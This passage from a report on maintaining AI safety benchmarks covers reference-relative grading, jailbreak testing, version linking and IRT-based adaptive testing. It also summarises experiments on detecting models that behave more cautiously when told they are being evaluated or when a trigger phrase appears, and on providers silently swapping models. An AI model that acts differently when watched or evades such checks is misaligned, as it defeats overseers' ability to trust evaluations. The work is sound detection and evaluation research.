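| Very Good | S* of 0.5 or less | up to 1% | up to 0.5% |
| Good | S* between 0.5 and 1.5 | 1% to 3% | 0.5% to 1.5% |
| Fair | S* from 1.5 to just under 3 | 3% to 6% | 1.5% to 3% |
| Poor | S* of 3 or more | 6% or more | 3% or more |

A chatbot that gives unsafe responses 2% of the time is rated Good under the first reference and Fair under the second, even though its behaviour hasn't changed. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time, raising the standard for everyone.

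A single new model could cause such a change. Among the 2024 systems in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the small open model Gemma 2 9B was graded Very Good, so its unsafe rate was at most half the reference rate. The reference is the second-best accessible system, so adding another small open model as safe as Gemma would cut the reference rate by at least half. Every system above three quarters of the old reference rate would then be graded Fair or worse.

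A rising standard suits a buyer choosing between current products, but not a contract that requires a grade of Good for three years or a chart of progress over time. For those purposes, the report should give the system's unsafe rate, along with the name, date and unsafe rate of the reference. When the reference changes, maintainers can then regrade every earlier system by dividing its stored unsafe rate by the new reference rate, without rerunning the tests. Only Excellent keeps a fixed meaning, and once the reference rate falls to 0.2%, there is no room left for Very Good.

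The judge's errors also affect the grades. Ghosh and colleagues say that using the same judge for the reference substantially reduces the effect, because false alarms raise both rates. But false alarms push the ratio of the two rates towards 1. Suppose a system is unsafe 1% of the time and the reference 2% of the time, and the judge wrongly flags 2% of safe responses but catches every unsafe one. The measured rates are then about 3% and 4%, and the ratio is 0.75 instead of 0.5, so the system is graded Good when it should be graded Very Good.

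### The jailbreak benchmark

AILuminate's ordinary prompts show little about how a chatbot responds to a *jailbreak*, a prompt that a user has designed to get around its safeguards. In October 2025, Goel, Parrish and colleagues, in *AILuminate Security* (2025), introduced version 0.5 of a separate benchmark for this. They gave each system 1,200 ordinary prompts from the public part of AILuminate and then the same requests in disguise. Some disguises wrapped the request in a story or a false claim of authority, while others used codes or less common languages. The headline measure is

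Resilience Gap = safe rate on ordinary prompts − safe rate under attack

They tested 39 unnamed text models with open weights. Under attack, the average safe rate fell from 79.9% to 60.1%. Every model's safe rate fell, but four models kept the same grade, while 29 dropped one grade and six dropped two. In a smaller test of five models that also accept images, one did better under attack.

No model earned a jailbreak grade above Good, which is not a demanding standard on this benchmark. The cut-offs in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* imply that the reference's unsafe rate was about 15.4%, so a model could respond unsafely to as many as 23% of prompts and still be graded Good.

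These grades aren't comparable with the v1.0 safety grades, because Goel and colleagues changed both the judge and the reference. The old judge was an ensemble that MLCommons had designed for systems that mostly respond safely, and some of its models couldn't process long attack prompts. Goel and colleagues therefore scored the ordinary prompts again with the new judge and reference. This is the right way to handle a change of judge, and both halves of the Resilience Gap now at least use the same method.

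The new judge is much less accurate than a tester would want. The researchers applied all the attack techniques to 921 items with known answers, and the judge passed 17.1% of the unsafe responses and flagged 29.7% of the safe ones. Correcting for those error rates lowers the measured unsafe rate under attack from 39.9% to about 19%. The same correction doesn't work for ordinary prompts, where the judge flagged only 20.1% of responses. If it had wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe responses there too, it would have flagged at least 29.7% of all responses, so its false alarm rate must be lower on ordinary prompts.

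Part of the 19.8-point gap may therefore come from the judge making more mistakes under attack. The attacks probably still had a real effect, but its size is uncertain. MLCommons says the error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions.

The gap also depends on which attacks the maintainers include. The two most effective tactics lowered safety scores a great deal, while the least effective hardly changed them, and the benchmark weights every tactic equally. Dropping a few weak tactics from the next version will therefore make the average model look less safe, and adding some will make it look safer. Any change to the list of attacks creates a new version of the benchmark, even if the original 1,200 requests stay the same.

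### Which versions are current

MLCommons had planned to release version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark in the first quarter of 2026 and to update it regularly afterwards. In June 2026, its website still listed the draft Jailbreak v0.5, along with Safety v1.0. MLCommons doesn't appear to have announced a newer version of either since, so these are probably still current in late 2026.

MLCommons (2025) released "v1.1" of the safety benchmark in February 2025 to add French, but labels the French results 1.0. The June page lists Chinese as one of the safety benchmark's languages and, further down, as still in development. A tester who quotes a grade should therefore give the benchmark, version, language and test date. Both benchmarks use single prompts, so neither covers an agent like the retailer's. A separate MLCommons group is working on tests for agents, according to *The Widening Gap Between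 AI Safety and AI Security*.

### Linking an old version to a new one

When maintainers replace version 1 of a test with a harder version 2, users need to know how scores on the two compare. Suppose five older systems average 0.90 on version 1 and 0.80 on version 2, and a new system scores 0.85 on version 2. The new system is five points above the older systems' average on the same test, but anyone who compares its score with their published version 1 average will see a decline from 0.90 to 0.85.

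This comparison needs no conversion because all six systems took version 2. To continue a trend line that began with version 1, the maintainers have to convert the new system's score to the version 1 scale. The simplest way is to add the *offset*, the average difference between scores on the two versions, which is 0.10 here. The converted score is 0.95.

Adding a constant stops working near the maximum, where a score of 0.92 on version 2 would become an impossible 1.02. Maintainers can avoid this by using log-odds, ln(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)), where *s* is the score. The older systems' averages become 2.20 and 1.39, an offset of 0.81. The new system's 0.85 becomes 1.73, and adding 0.81 gives 2.54, which converts back to about 0.93. This is two points lower than adding a constant would give, so maintainers should state in the report which method they used.

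The offset also differs between systems. If the five older systems lost 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 points, the maintainers can be 95% confident that the average loss is between about 6 and 14 points. But the loss for any one new system could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 20 points, so its converted score of 0.95 is a rough estimate. Testing more systems would narrow the range for the average, but individual systems would still respond differently to the new items.

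The systems tested on both versions should come from several developers and cover the range of scores that users care about. At least some should have open weights, because a company can withdraw or alter a model it hosts. MLCommons used OLMo, an open model from a nonprofit, as a control in AILuminate because it was older and less optimised for safety. Maintainers could keep such a model as a fixed point for years. But OLMo was graded Poor, and results from such a low-scoring system reveal little about the offset among the safest ones.

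If the older systems are no longer available, maintainers can keep some items, called *anchor items*, in both versions and use an old system's stored responses to them in place of a new run. The anchors should have the same mix of risks and difficulty as the whole test, and there have to be enough of them to distinguish a real change from chance. A rise from 0.88 to 0.93 is only about 1.2 standard errors with 100 anchors, which could easily be chance, but about 3.8 with 1,000.

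Anchors stay in use longest, so they have the most time to leak. If a new system scores much higher than older systems on the anchors but no higher on the new items, it has probably been exposed to the anchors. For example, the older systems might average 0.90 on the anchors and 0.77 on the new items, while the new system scores 0.99 and 0.77. In that case, the maintainers should drop the anchors from the link and rely on systems that have been tested on both versions.

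Linking also fails if the two versions measure different things. No offset can convert a score for refusing typed requests into a score for an agent's payments, or an ordinary safety score into a jailbreak score. Linking fails too if every older system scored close to 1 on version 1, because version 2 may reveal differences between those systems that their scores hide. In such cases, starting a new series and marking the break on the chart is more honest. If the judge has also changed, the maintainers should rescore the stored responses before calculating any offset.

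### Ways to refresh the items

Maintainers have three main ways to bring in new items.

| Option | Cost | Comparability | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate in hidden reserve items | High at the start, low later | Good if all items come from one random pool | The reserve ages along with the rest |
| Use dated items | Continual writing and checking | Weak unless maintainers link each batch | Difficulty varies between batches |
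| Publish numbered releases | High at each release | Good within a version, needs a link between versions | Items can leak or age between releases |

Rotating in reserve items is the cheapest response to a leak, since the maintainers have already paid for them. It doesn't help with concept shift, because reserve prompts from 2024 contain no scams or slang from 2026, even if they never leaked.

When test items are dated, the tester uses only those that appeared after the model's training ended, which requires knowing when that was. For example, the American mathematics contest AIME provides a new set of problems every year. A safety tester could write a monthly batch from recent complaints and incident reports, which would also help with concept shift. But someone has to check each batch, and a harder batch can look like a decline in safety.

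MLPerf, MLCommons' family of speed benchmarks, shows how numbered releases can work. In version 6.0 of one of its suites, MLCommons (2026) added or updated five of the 11 tests for data centres. The other six carried over, so users could still compare some results with the previous version. The update relied on a lot of donated work from member companies, including Meta and Shopify. A safety benchmark with fewer sponsors may struggle to get as much help.

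Another MLPerf practice would make linking easier. In a benchmark for personal computers, MLCommons upgraded one of the required language models and added another as "experimental", according to *MLPerf Client v2.0 Expands AI PC Benchmarking with Image Generation* (2026). A safety benchmark could include new items as experimental for one release, with a separate score that doesn't count towards the grade. Every system in that release would be tested on both the old and new items, so the maintainers would get the data for linking without extra runs.

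For a small platform, the best compromise is probably to release a new version each year and rotate some items between releases. A small dated batch of items can then give early warning that the main set no longer matches current cases.

### Getting more from a saturated benchmark

Two models can solve the same problem in very different ways and receive the same score. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, examines whether transcripts of correct solutions can still show which model is more capable.

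The researchers grouped models by half-year of release. They used seven or eight models from one period as references and eight from the next as targets. An item counted as saturated if the three strongest reference models all solved it. For each target, they kept only the transcripts of correct answers to saturated items, so scores could not distinguish the targets. They tried to predict each target's ability on the remaining, harder items from these transcripts. They measured ability with a statistical model that estimates each item's difficulty, and held those difficulties fixed from one period to the next, much as anchor items stay fixed between versions.

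The best of the four methods was pairwise judging, in which an LLM compares transcripts from two models for evidence of ability. Across 16 target models and four subjects (science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity), its mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gives every new model the average ability of the reference models. This reduces the typical error from about 1.2 units to 0.5. However, the baseline is easy to beat because new models tend to be better than old ones. The other methods scored single transcripts or used features such as length, and none did significantly better than the baseline overall.

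Much of the useful information was in the models' reasoning. When the researchers removed it, the error rose by a factor of three to four in coding, cybersecurity and science. This is a problem for anyone testing commercial models, because providers usually hide the reasoning. Even with the reasoning hidden, pairwise judging beat the baseline on coding for all six commercial models in the study.

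The method failed badly when the first reasoning models appeared in early 2025. In mathematics, its squared error was 6.20 for five reasoning models, all of which it rated far too low, compared with 0.24 for three other models from the same period. Hiding the models' reasoning from the judge roughly halved the error for the reasoning models, but that difference could be due to chance. In mathematics and science, the method was no better than the baseline in four of the ten periods tested.

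A tester therefore shouldn't use this method to conclude that a new kind of model is too weak to be dangerous. The method is most likely to underestimate such models, and an underestimate could lead a developer to release one with too few safeguards. The method may still be useful for ranking familiar kinds of models while the maintainers write harder items.

The study covers ability, so it doesn't show that pairwise judging works for safety tests. But safe responses can also differ in ways that the score doesn't show. In a pilot test with images, Ghosh and colleagues found that some open models seemed safe only because they had misunderstood the request. A better model with the same safeguards might understand the request and comply. This is another reason to read a sample of the responses that passed.

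### When to revise, demote or retire a test

Maintainers should decide on their criteria for retiring a test before the results come in, or they may be tempted to keep a test that makes their own system look good.

Maintainers should revise a test if the requirement it checks still matters and they can repair the fault. Repairable faults include a minority of broken items, outdated labels, and leaked items that can be replaced from the reserve. The revised test gets a new version number and a link to the previous version.

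A test should become a regression check if every system that users are likely to consider passes it and a review finds the items sound, current and unfamiliar to the systems. A sample of the items may then be enough. In a sample of 200 items, a fall from 99% to 95% safe responses is about 2.4 standard errors. The tester should keep the full set for severe harms, where one failure matters.

Retiring a test makes sense if the requirement no longer applies, if too many items have leaked to replace them all, if nobody maintains the test any more, or if a newer test covers the same risk. If there is no replacement, as when OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, the platform should mark the risk as untested, because users couldn't rely on a score from the old test.

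Users also have to find out about these decisions, but benchmarks have no standard way to announce them, as Li and colleagues point out. AILuminate, however, requires anyone who publishes a result to give the version number and to state that results from deprecated versions are "obsolete and should not be used for safety assessment ...", according to Ghosh and colleagues. Developers may still use old versions internally, and researchers may report their results alongside those from the newest version. MLCommons still lists version 1.0 as current, so the rule has probably had little use so far. It also applies only to people who publish results, not to platforms that still offer an old version.

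The UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, is developing a "Benchmarks' Benchmark" to assess how reliable benchmarks are, according to MLCommons' *Resources*. The Benchmarks' Benchmark lists ways a benchmark can fail and what its maintainers have done about each. For example, AILuminate's entry records that MLCommons avoided publicly available sources for its prompts but had not searched the web for copies of them. This list helps testers choose a benchmark, but they also need to know if the benchmark's status changes later.

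The need is growing as more benchmarks come out. On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan (2026), a security company that also runs private evaluations for AI developers, launched a public tracker with 17 safety benchmarks, 12 of them new and developed with NVIDIA. A platform that offers dozens of tests could label each one as experimental, current, regression only or obsolete, and show the label in the menu and in every report. When a label changes, the notice should give the date, the reason, the replacement and any offset, and state whether earlier passes still count. If the platform records which version each report used, it can send the notice to the people who relied on the old result.

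## Adaptive testing that selects items from a calibrated bank

Running dozens of full benchmarks can take days, and many of the responses add almost no information. If nearly every chatbot refuses a crude request for bomb instructions, another refusal doesn't help a tester tell a careful chatbot from a careless one. Examiners in education avoid this waste with *computerised adaptive testing* (CAT), in which a computer chooses each question based on the candidate's earlier answers. AI testers can do the same with an existing bank of items. This method, called *item selection*, can rank systems with far fewer prompts, but it relies on item ratings from older models.

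### How item response theory scores a system

The ratings come from *item response theory* (IRT), a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for exams. A common version has two ratings per item:

P(safe) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

P(safe) is the chance that a system responds safely to the item, and σ turns any number into a probability. θ (theta) is the system's *latent safety*, a tendency that testers can't observe directly, so they infer it from the responses. The item's *difficulty*, b, is the value of θ at which P(safe) is 50%. Its *discrimination*, a, is how sharply P(safe) rises as θ increases.

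Suppose an item has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2. Systems at θ = 0, 1 and 2 would respond safely 12%, 50% and 88% of the time. With a discrimination of 0.5, the figures would be 38%, 50% and 62%, so the item would separate the three systems much less clearly.

To *calibrate* a bank, testers run every item on many systems, and a program finds the values of θ, a and b that best fit the table of safe and unsafe responses. By convention, the average system has a θ of about 0, and most others fall between −2 and 2. The testers then keep the item values a and b fixed, so a new system can answer a small part of the bank and still get a θ on the same scale.

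θ is not a pass rate. *Position* (2025), a critique of AI evaluation, points out that two systems with equal accuracy can receive different abilities if their errors fall on items with different discrimination. This happened with ATLAS, an adaptive test for LLMs that Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, built at the University of Notre Dame. Two models that both scored 83.3% on a test of common sense received abilities of 1.2 and 0.6.

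In a safety test, this can give the more dangerous system the higher score, because an item's discrimination does not measure the severity of the harm it tests. Suppose an item about insults has a discrimination of 2 and one about nerve agents has 0.5. A chatbot that fails only the nerve-agent item will get a higher θ than one that fails only the insult item. Testers should give the items about severe harms to every system and report those results separately.

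### Choosing the next item

How much an item can add to the estimate of θ is its *information*:

I = a²P(1 − P)

Information is highest when P is one half, because the result is then hardest to predict. Doubling the discrimination of such an item makes it four times as informative. The test is a loop:

1. Start with an estimate of θ, usually 0.
2. Calculate the information of every unused item at that estimate, and ask the item with the most.
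3. Have the judge score the response.
4. Estimate θ again from all the responses so far.
5. Stop when the estimate is precise enough or the budget runs out. Otherwise, return to step 2.

Suppose the estimate is 0 and the bank has three items left:

| Discrimination (a) | Difficulty (b) | Chance of a safe response | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 12% | 0.42 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.2% | 0.01 |

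The tester asks the item with a difficulty of 1. If the prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a safe response raises the estimate to 1. An unsafe response lowers it only to −0.17, because an unsafe response was already likely. If the judge wrongly flags a safe response, the estimate ends up more than one unit too low, and a ten-item test leaves few chances to correct the error.

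The standard error of the estimate is about 1 ÷ √(total information), so a tester can stop at a chosen precision. ATLAS stops when the standard error falls to a set limit, but it always gives at least 30 items and never more than 500. With a limit of 0.1, it used an average of 41 items from a bank of 5,600 on HellaSwag, another test of common sense. However, its estimates differed from the full-bank estimates by 0.157 on average, while a standard error of 0.1 should mean an average error of about 0.08. One likely reason is that the formula treats the item ratings as exact, although they are estimates too. A tester should therefore check the real error on systems that have taken the full test before trusting a stopping rule.

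Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, introduced Fluid Benchmarking, the method that recent safety studies build on. They calibrated six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning on 102 models, then tested six other models at many points during training. On MMLU, a large general-knowledge test, Fluid Benchmarking gave steadier scores than a random sample with fifty times as many questions, and its rankings better predicted the models' rankings on a related benchmark.

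Adaptive tests also contained fewer mislabelled items, averaging 0.01 per 100 MMLU items, compared with 0.75 in random samples of the same size. Mislabelled items tend to have low discrimination, so the adaptive test rarely selects them. An operator can also use the discrimination ratings to decide which items people should review first.

Adaptive testing has practical drawbacks that prompt counts don't capture. A harness can send 1,000 fixed prompts at once, but an adaptive test must wait for each verdict before choosing the next item, which makes human judges impractical. If the program always picks the most informative item, similar systems will get almost the same items, and those items are the most likely to leak. ATLAS reduces this risk by choosing at random among the five most informative items. As a result, it gave the average item to no more than 12% of the models it tested.

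### How much testing the method saves

Two studies from 2026 apply these methods to safety benchmarks. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) used six benchmarks with 29 to 82 models each. The researchers repeatedly set aside ten models at random, calibrated the bank on the rest, and compared the ten models' ranking on a short test with their ranking on the full benchmark. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical. With ten models, swapping two pairs that are each two places apart gives about 0.90, the level the researchers aimed for.

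The table shows how many adaptively chosen items it took to reach 0.90 and how well other tests of the same length did. The "fixed subset" is one set of informative items that every model receives.

| Benchmark | Items in full | Adaptive items needed | Adaptive | Fixed subset | Random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
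| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | not reached with 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Where adaptive testing reached 0.90, it saved between 80% and 99.9% of the prompts. Fixed subsets saved nearly as much, between 80% and 99.8%. They are also easier to use, because every system gets the same items and the harness can send them all at once.

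Much of the 99.9% saving on AIR-Bench comes from the benchmark's redundancy. Using only 38 items saves 99.3%, and the correlation was 0.93 when those items were picked at random and 0.94 when they were picked adaptively. On HarmBench, random items did as well as adaptively chosen ones.

On SafetyBench, random items did far better than adaptively chosen ones, passing 0.90 with about 556 items. SafetyBench had only 29 models, and each calibration used 19 of them to rate more than 11,000 items. Some items must have separated those 19 models well by luck, and the adaptive test would have favoured those items. This probably explains part of the gap, although adaptive testing did better on WMDP, which had equally few models.

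In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an item's apparent discrimination can be luck. They split their models into two halves and calibrated the bank on each. The 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other half on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench. Adding priors that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised these figures to 68% and 76%. Anyone who calibrates a bank on a few dozen or a few hundred models should make this correction.

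Their study is larger, with 192 models and 5,255 items from eight benchmarks. They calibrated on 75% of the models and tested on the other 25%, repeating this over 20 random splits. About ten adaptive items were enough to rank the held-out models on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 and 97–99% fewer items than the full benchmarks. Errors in the estimated scores were 18–34% lower than with ten random items. By 50 items, random sampling matched or beat the adaptive test on five of the eight benchmarks.

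Adaptive testing therefore helps most when tests are very short. With 50 or 100 prompts per benchmark, a random sample often gives much the same result and needs no calibration. Many single-prompt tests are also cheap to run in full. Spagliardi and colleagues spent about $100 to run 29 models on all of SafetyBench and WMDP. Savings would matter more for tests of agents, where each item may take hours, but neither study includes such tests.

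A good ranking also doesn't show that a system meets a threshold. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a 25-item test of truthfulness that estimated scores on TruthfulQA with a typical error of about five percentage points. The error may be smaller for systems near the top of the scale, but a test that is typically off by five points can't show whether the retailer's chatbot is above 95%. Ten items will also usually miss a failure that occurs once in a hundred prompts.

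IRT can't reliably separate systems that have nearly perfect scores. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of the 77 models scored above 95%, and Spagliardi and colleagues found that their θ values still ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The difference between a score of 95.7% and one of 99.9% is real, since it means 43 failures in 1,000 items instead of one. But an estimate based on a single failure could change a lot if the tester ran the items again.

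### Why one safety score is misleading

The formula gives each system a single θ, which assumes that safety is one quantity. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this assumption by estimating each model's θ separately on each of the eight benchmarks and applying *factor analysis*, which looks for a small number of underlying traits that could explain why scores rise and fall together. For the 134 models with complete data, one factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

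The three factors were named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Strictness most clearly shows the problem with a single score. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness.

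A separate contextual-harm factor has less evidence behind it. That evidence comes from AdvBench and Health-ORSC, a set of health-related requests, which are the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by simple text matching. Their shared scoring method may explain part of the correlation between them. The statistical criteria also gave different numbers of factors, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider only the existence of at least two abilities a robust finding.

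An average score can mislead even when a test measures only two traits. Suppose chatbot A refuses 98% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones, while chatbot B refuses 90% and 10%. If refusing a harmful request and answering a harmless one both count as correct, A averages 79% and B averages 90%, so B looks better even though it helps with five times as many harmful requests.

Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score, so that refusing raises the score on every benchmark, makes the average easier to estimate from a few items. It raised the rank correlation between a 25-item test and the full average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard from 0.79 to 0.96. But the average then measures how readily a system refuses, and a chatbot that refused everything would rank first. In the example, A would score 69% and B 50%.

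The platform should report separate figures for harmful and harmless requests instead of a single average, and calibrate a separate bank for each. The negative correlation describes the models in the study and doesn't prove that every developer faces the same trade-off. A single average could hide the progress of a developer who improves one figure without lowering the other.

### How a calibrated bank ages

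A bank can lose precision as systems become safer, even if nobody leaks or changes an item. Suppose its 25 hardest items all have a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 3. For a system at θ = 3, each item provides information of 1, so the standard error from all 25 is 1 ÷ √25 = 0.2. A system at θ = 5 responds safely to each item 98% of the time, so the information per item falls to 0.07 and the standard error rises to 0.75. Reducing the standard error to 0.2 again would take about 354 such items.

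The system at θ = 5 also has about a 64% chance of responding safely to all 25 items. If it does, the responses set no upper limit on θ, and the estimate depends largely on the starting assumption. With the normal distribution from the earlier example, every system that passes all 25 items gets an estimate of about 4.2, whether its true θ is 5 or 8.

If no model in the calibration group passed an item, the data show only that it was too hard for all of them, not how hard it is. Hofmann and colleagues warn that a stronger new model will quickly reach these items, and that a fixed calibration can't rank them by difficulty. They recommend updating the difficulty ratings regularly.

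An item's difficulty can also change as systems become more capable. If older chatbots passed an item only because they misunderstood the request, the item is rated easy. A newer chatbot that understands the request may comply, but an adaptive test will rarely give an easy item to a system that seems safe.

Calibration can remove the items that matter most for regression testing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped items on which every model got the same result, since these can't separate the models, and Spagliardi and colleagues did the same when building their fixed subsets. Dropping these items makes sense for ranking, but the operator should keep them for regression tests.

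Neither study tests models released after calibration. Both hold out models at random, so a held-out model usually has close relatives in the calibration group. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, for example, include 36 Qwen models, and the newest Anthropic models they list are Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, both from 2025. They acknowledge that the same items may not remain informative for future models, and Spagliardi and colleagues say that the ratings are specific to the models they tested. The reported savings therefore apply to systems similar to those in the calibration group and remain a hypothesis for a new leading model.

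Studies of ability tests show what might happen when newer models take a test calibrated on older ones. Li and colleagues at Notre Dame calibrated ATLAS on 2,998 models from before May 2024 and tested it on 322 later ones, using ARC, a set of science questions. With the strictest stopping rule, the average error in ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when the models were split at random. Converted back to percentages, the error was 4.4 points instead of 3.2, which is tolerable for many purposes.

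*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reports a much worse result from a harder test, in which methods were calibrated on the weaker half or weaker 70% of models and tested on the strongest 30%. Almost every method that relied on patterns among the calibration models did worse than the average of a random sample of items. The exception, AIPW, uses predictions to adjust the result from a random sample, much as prediction-powered inference does. It was less accurate than the other methods when the tested models resembled the calibration models.

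The two results are compatible. Many of the later models in the ATLAS test were probably no stronger than the earlier ones, so their release date mattered less than whether they fell within the calibrated range. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), which is about choosing whole benchmarks instead of items, also reports that on one collection of tests, later models were harder for every method to predict than randomly held-out ones.

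New models can score above a test's intended range within weeks. In *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the results of seven models to select 1,696 questions about everyday life in Taiwan. Those models scored between 46.9% and 74.6% on the selected questions. Within six weeks, newer models had scored above that range. Of the 108 models now on the public leaderboard, 22 are above it, and the best scores 91.6%.

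### Checking and recalibrating the bank

The simplest way to detect this kind of ageing is to add a random sample of items to each adaptive test. Suppose a system's θ implies that it would respond safely to 97% of the bank, but it responds safely to only 92% of 200 random items. The gap is about four standard errors, so the ratings probably don't fit this system, and the tester should rely on the random sample or run the full test. Another warning sign is an adaptive test that keeps choosing from the same few hardest items.

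To recalibrate, the operator runs the bank on newer systems, adds harder items and estimates the ratings again. The new scale won't match the old one, because the convention places the average system at 0. An unchanged system will get a lower θ after recalibration on a safer group of systems.

Anchor items that appear in both calibrations can link the scales. Suppose three anchors had difficulties of 0, 1 and 2 in the old calibration and −1, −0.5 and 0 in the new one. The old difficulties are twice as far apart, and their average is 1 where the new average is −0.5. The conversion is therefore

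old θ = 2 × new θ + 2

A score of 0.5 on the new scale corresponds to 3 on the old one. Before calculating this conversion, the operator should remove any anchor whose difficulty has shifted much more than the others'.

Recalibrating from the full history of responses takes more computation as the bank grows. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, developed by researchers at the language-learning company Duolingo, that needs less computation for exams whose banks change continually. The method calibrates each period separately, links the results and combines them. A safety platform could treat each quarter's systems as one period, but its ratings would be less certain because it would have far fewer test-takers than Duolingo.

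### Detecting unusual responses and silent model changes

Evaluators can also use a calibrated bank to detect unlikely patterns in a system's responses. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of passing an easy item and a 10% chance of passing a hard one. Passing only the easy item has a probability of 81%, while passing only the hard one has a probability of 1%, though the pass rate is 50% in both cases. A *person-fit* statistic adds up such evidence over the whole test and compares it with what is normal for a system at that θ.

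Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this method to look for models that behave differently when they know they are being tested. In a system prompt, they told models that an evaluation was under way and to be as cautious as possible, either on every item, only in their weakest category of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. The test used 196 HarmBench items, with a cut-off that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models.

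Person-fit analysis detected 90% of the runs where the model was more cautious in one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. It detected only 35% of the runs where the model was more cautious on every item, because such a model looks much like a safer one.

An *ability-shift* check can catch that case if the tester has an earlier estimate of θ. The tester gives the system 40 items and compares the new estimate with the old one. This check caught 84% of the runs in which the system was cautious throughout. Together, the two checks caught between 94% and 97% of each type.

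These rates come from about 30 runs of each type, and the models were following an instruction. A model that its developer had trained to evade the checks could be much harder to catch. Combining the checks can't lower the false-alarm rate below the 10% of person-fit alone. If 2% of systems behaved this way, and the checks caught 95% of them with 10% false alarms, only about 16% of flags would be correct. A flag is a reason to read the transcripts. It may also mean the system is a new kind that the bank's ratings no longer fit.

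The same methods can reveal that a provider has changed a model without changing its name. Most companies reach a model through an *API*, an interface that lets their software send prompts to the provider's servers. The provider may change the model's settings or numerical precision, or serve a different model at the same address (the *endpoint*). The retailer's January test results would then describe a different system from the one it now uses.

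*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes on 29 of the 189 endpoints that researchers monitored every hour for more than four months. The endpoints came from ten providers. When the researchers asked providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, but Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with open weights, but this doesn't show that such models change more often, because they may also have made up most of the endpoints.

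Researchers have tracked the probabilities that a model assigns to its next word or part of a word, which costs very little but works only if the provider reveals them. Running ordinary benchmarks repeatedly costs much more, and *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) reports that a project that did this for five APIs stopped after 40 days because of the expense.

A short adaptive test costs less to run, and checking for a shift in ability will detect many changes. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data, 40-item tests could distinguish 99.5% of 8,911 pairs of models on at least one of the eight benchmarks. But the check can miss a change that makes a chatbot laxer about fraud and stricter about drugs, because the effects may cancel out in the ability estimate, θ.

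A *response fingerprint* can catch such a change because it compares responses item by item. The tester stores the verdicts on a fixed set of items and later runs the same items again. Even the 41 pairs that the ability tests couldn't separate disagreed on a median of 1,052 items across all eight benchmarks. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected new responses from 16 endpoints on 500 items each, they correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. The method also did not separate two listings that appeared to be the same model, but the sample is too small to establish a reliable false-alarm rate.

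Responses vary between runs, so the tester first has to know how often an endpoint's results on the same items differ from one run to the next. The median rate was 2.8% of items on a benchmark judged by a classifier, but 25% on TruthfulQA, where the judge measures similarity to reference answers. One endpoint's TruthfulQA results differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of items. Its usual rate was 2.0%, so its behaviour had almost certainly changed. The 33.6% would have looked much less unusual if the tester had compared it with the 25% median.

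Repeating a test also makes a false alarm more likely. A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a system that sends every endpoint the same fixed prompts and accumulates the evidence over time. It uses statistics called *e-values*, which let a tester check the results after every run without increasing the overall chance of a false alarm.

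The retailer could reasonably start with 200 stored prompts and a reliable judge. If about six verdicts normally change between runs and 20 change one week, the difference is nearly six standard errors, and the retailer should repeat its full safety tests. The fingerprint can't show which part of the application changed, so the retailer should also send some prompts directly to the model.

A matching fingerprint shows only that the system still behaves the same way on those prompts. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier work that found software-only checks unreliable when a provider makes a subtle substitution. A provider that recognised the stored prompts could send them to the original model and everything else to a cheaper one. Adding new prompts to each test makes this harder, but the tester has no earlier responses to compare them with.

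## Adaptive testing that generates new items and attacks

An adaptive test can only use prompts that someone has already written, however well it selects them. If the retailer's item bank has no item about paying refunds, the test can estimate θ precisely without covering refund fraud. An item bank from 2024 also lacks any attack invented in 2026.

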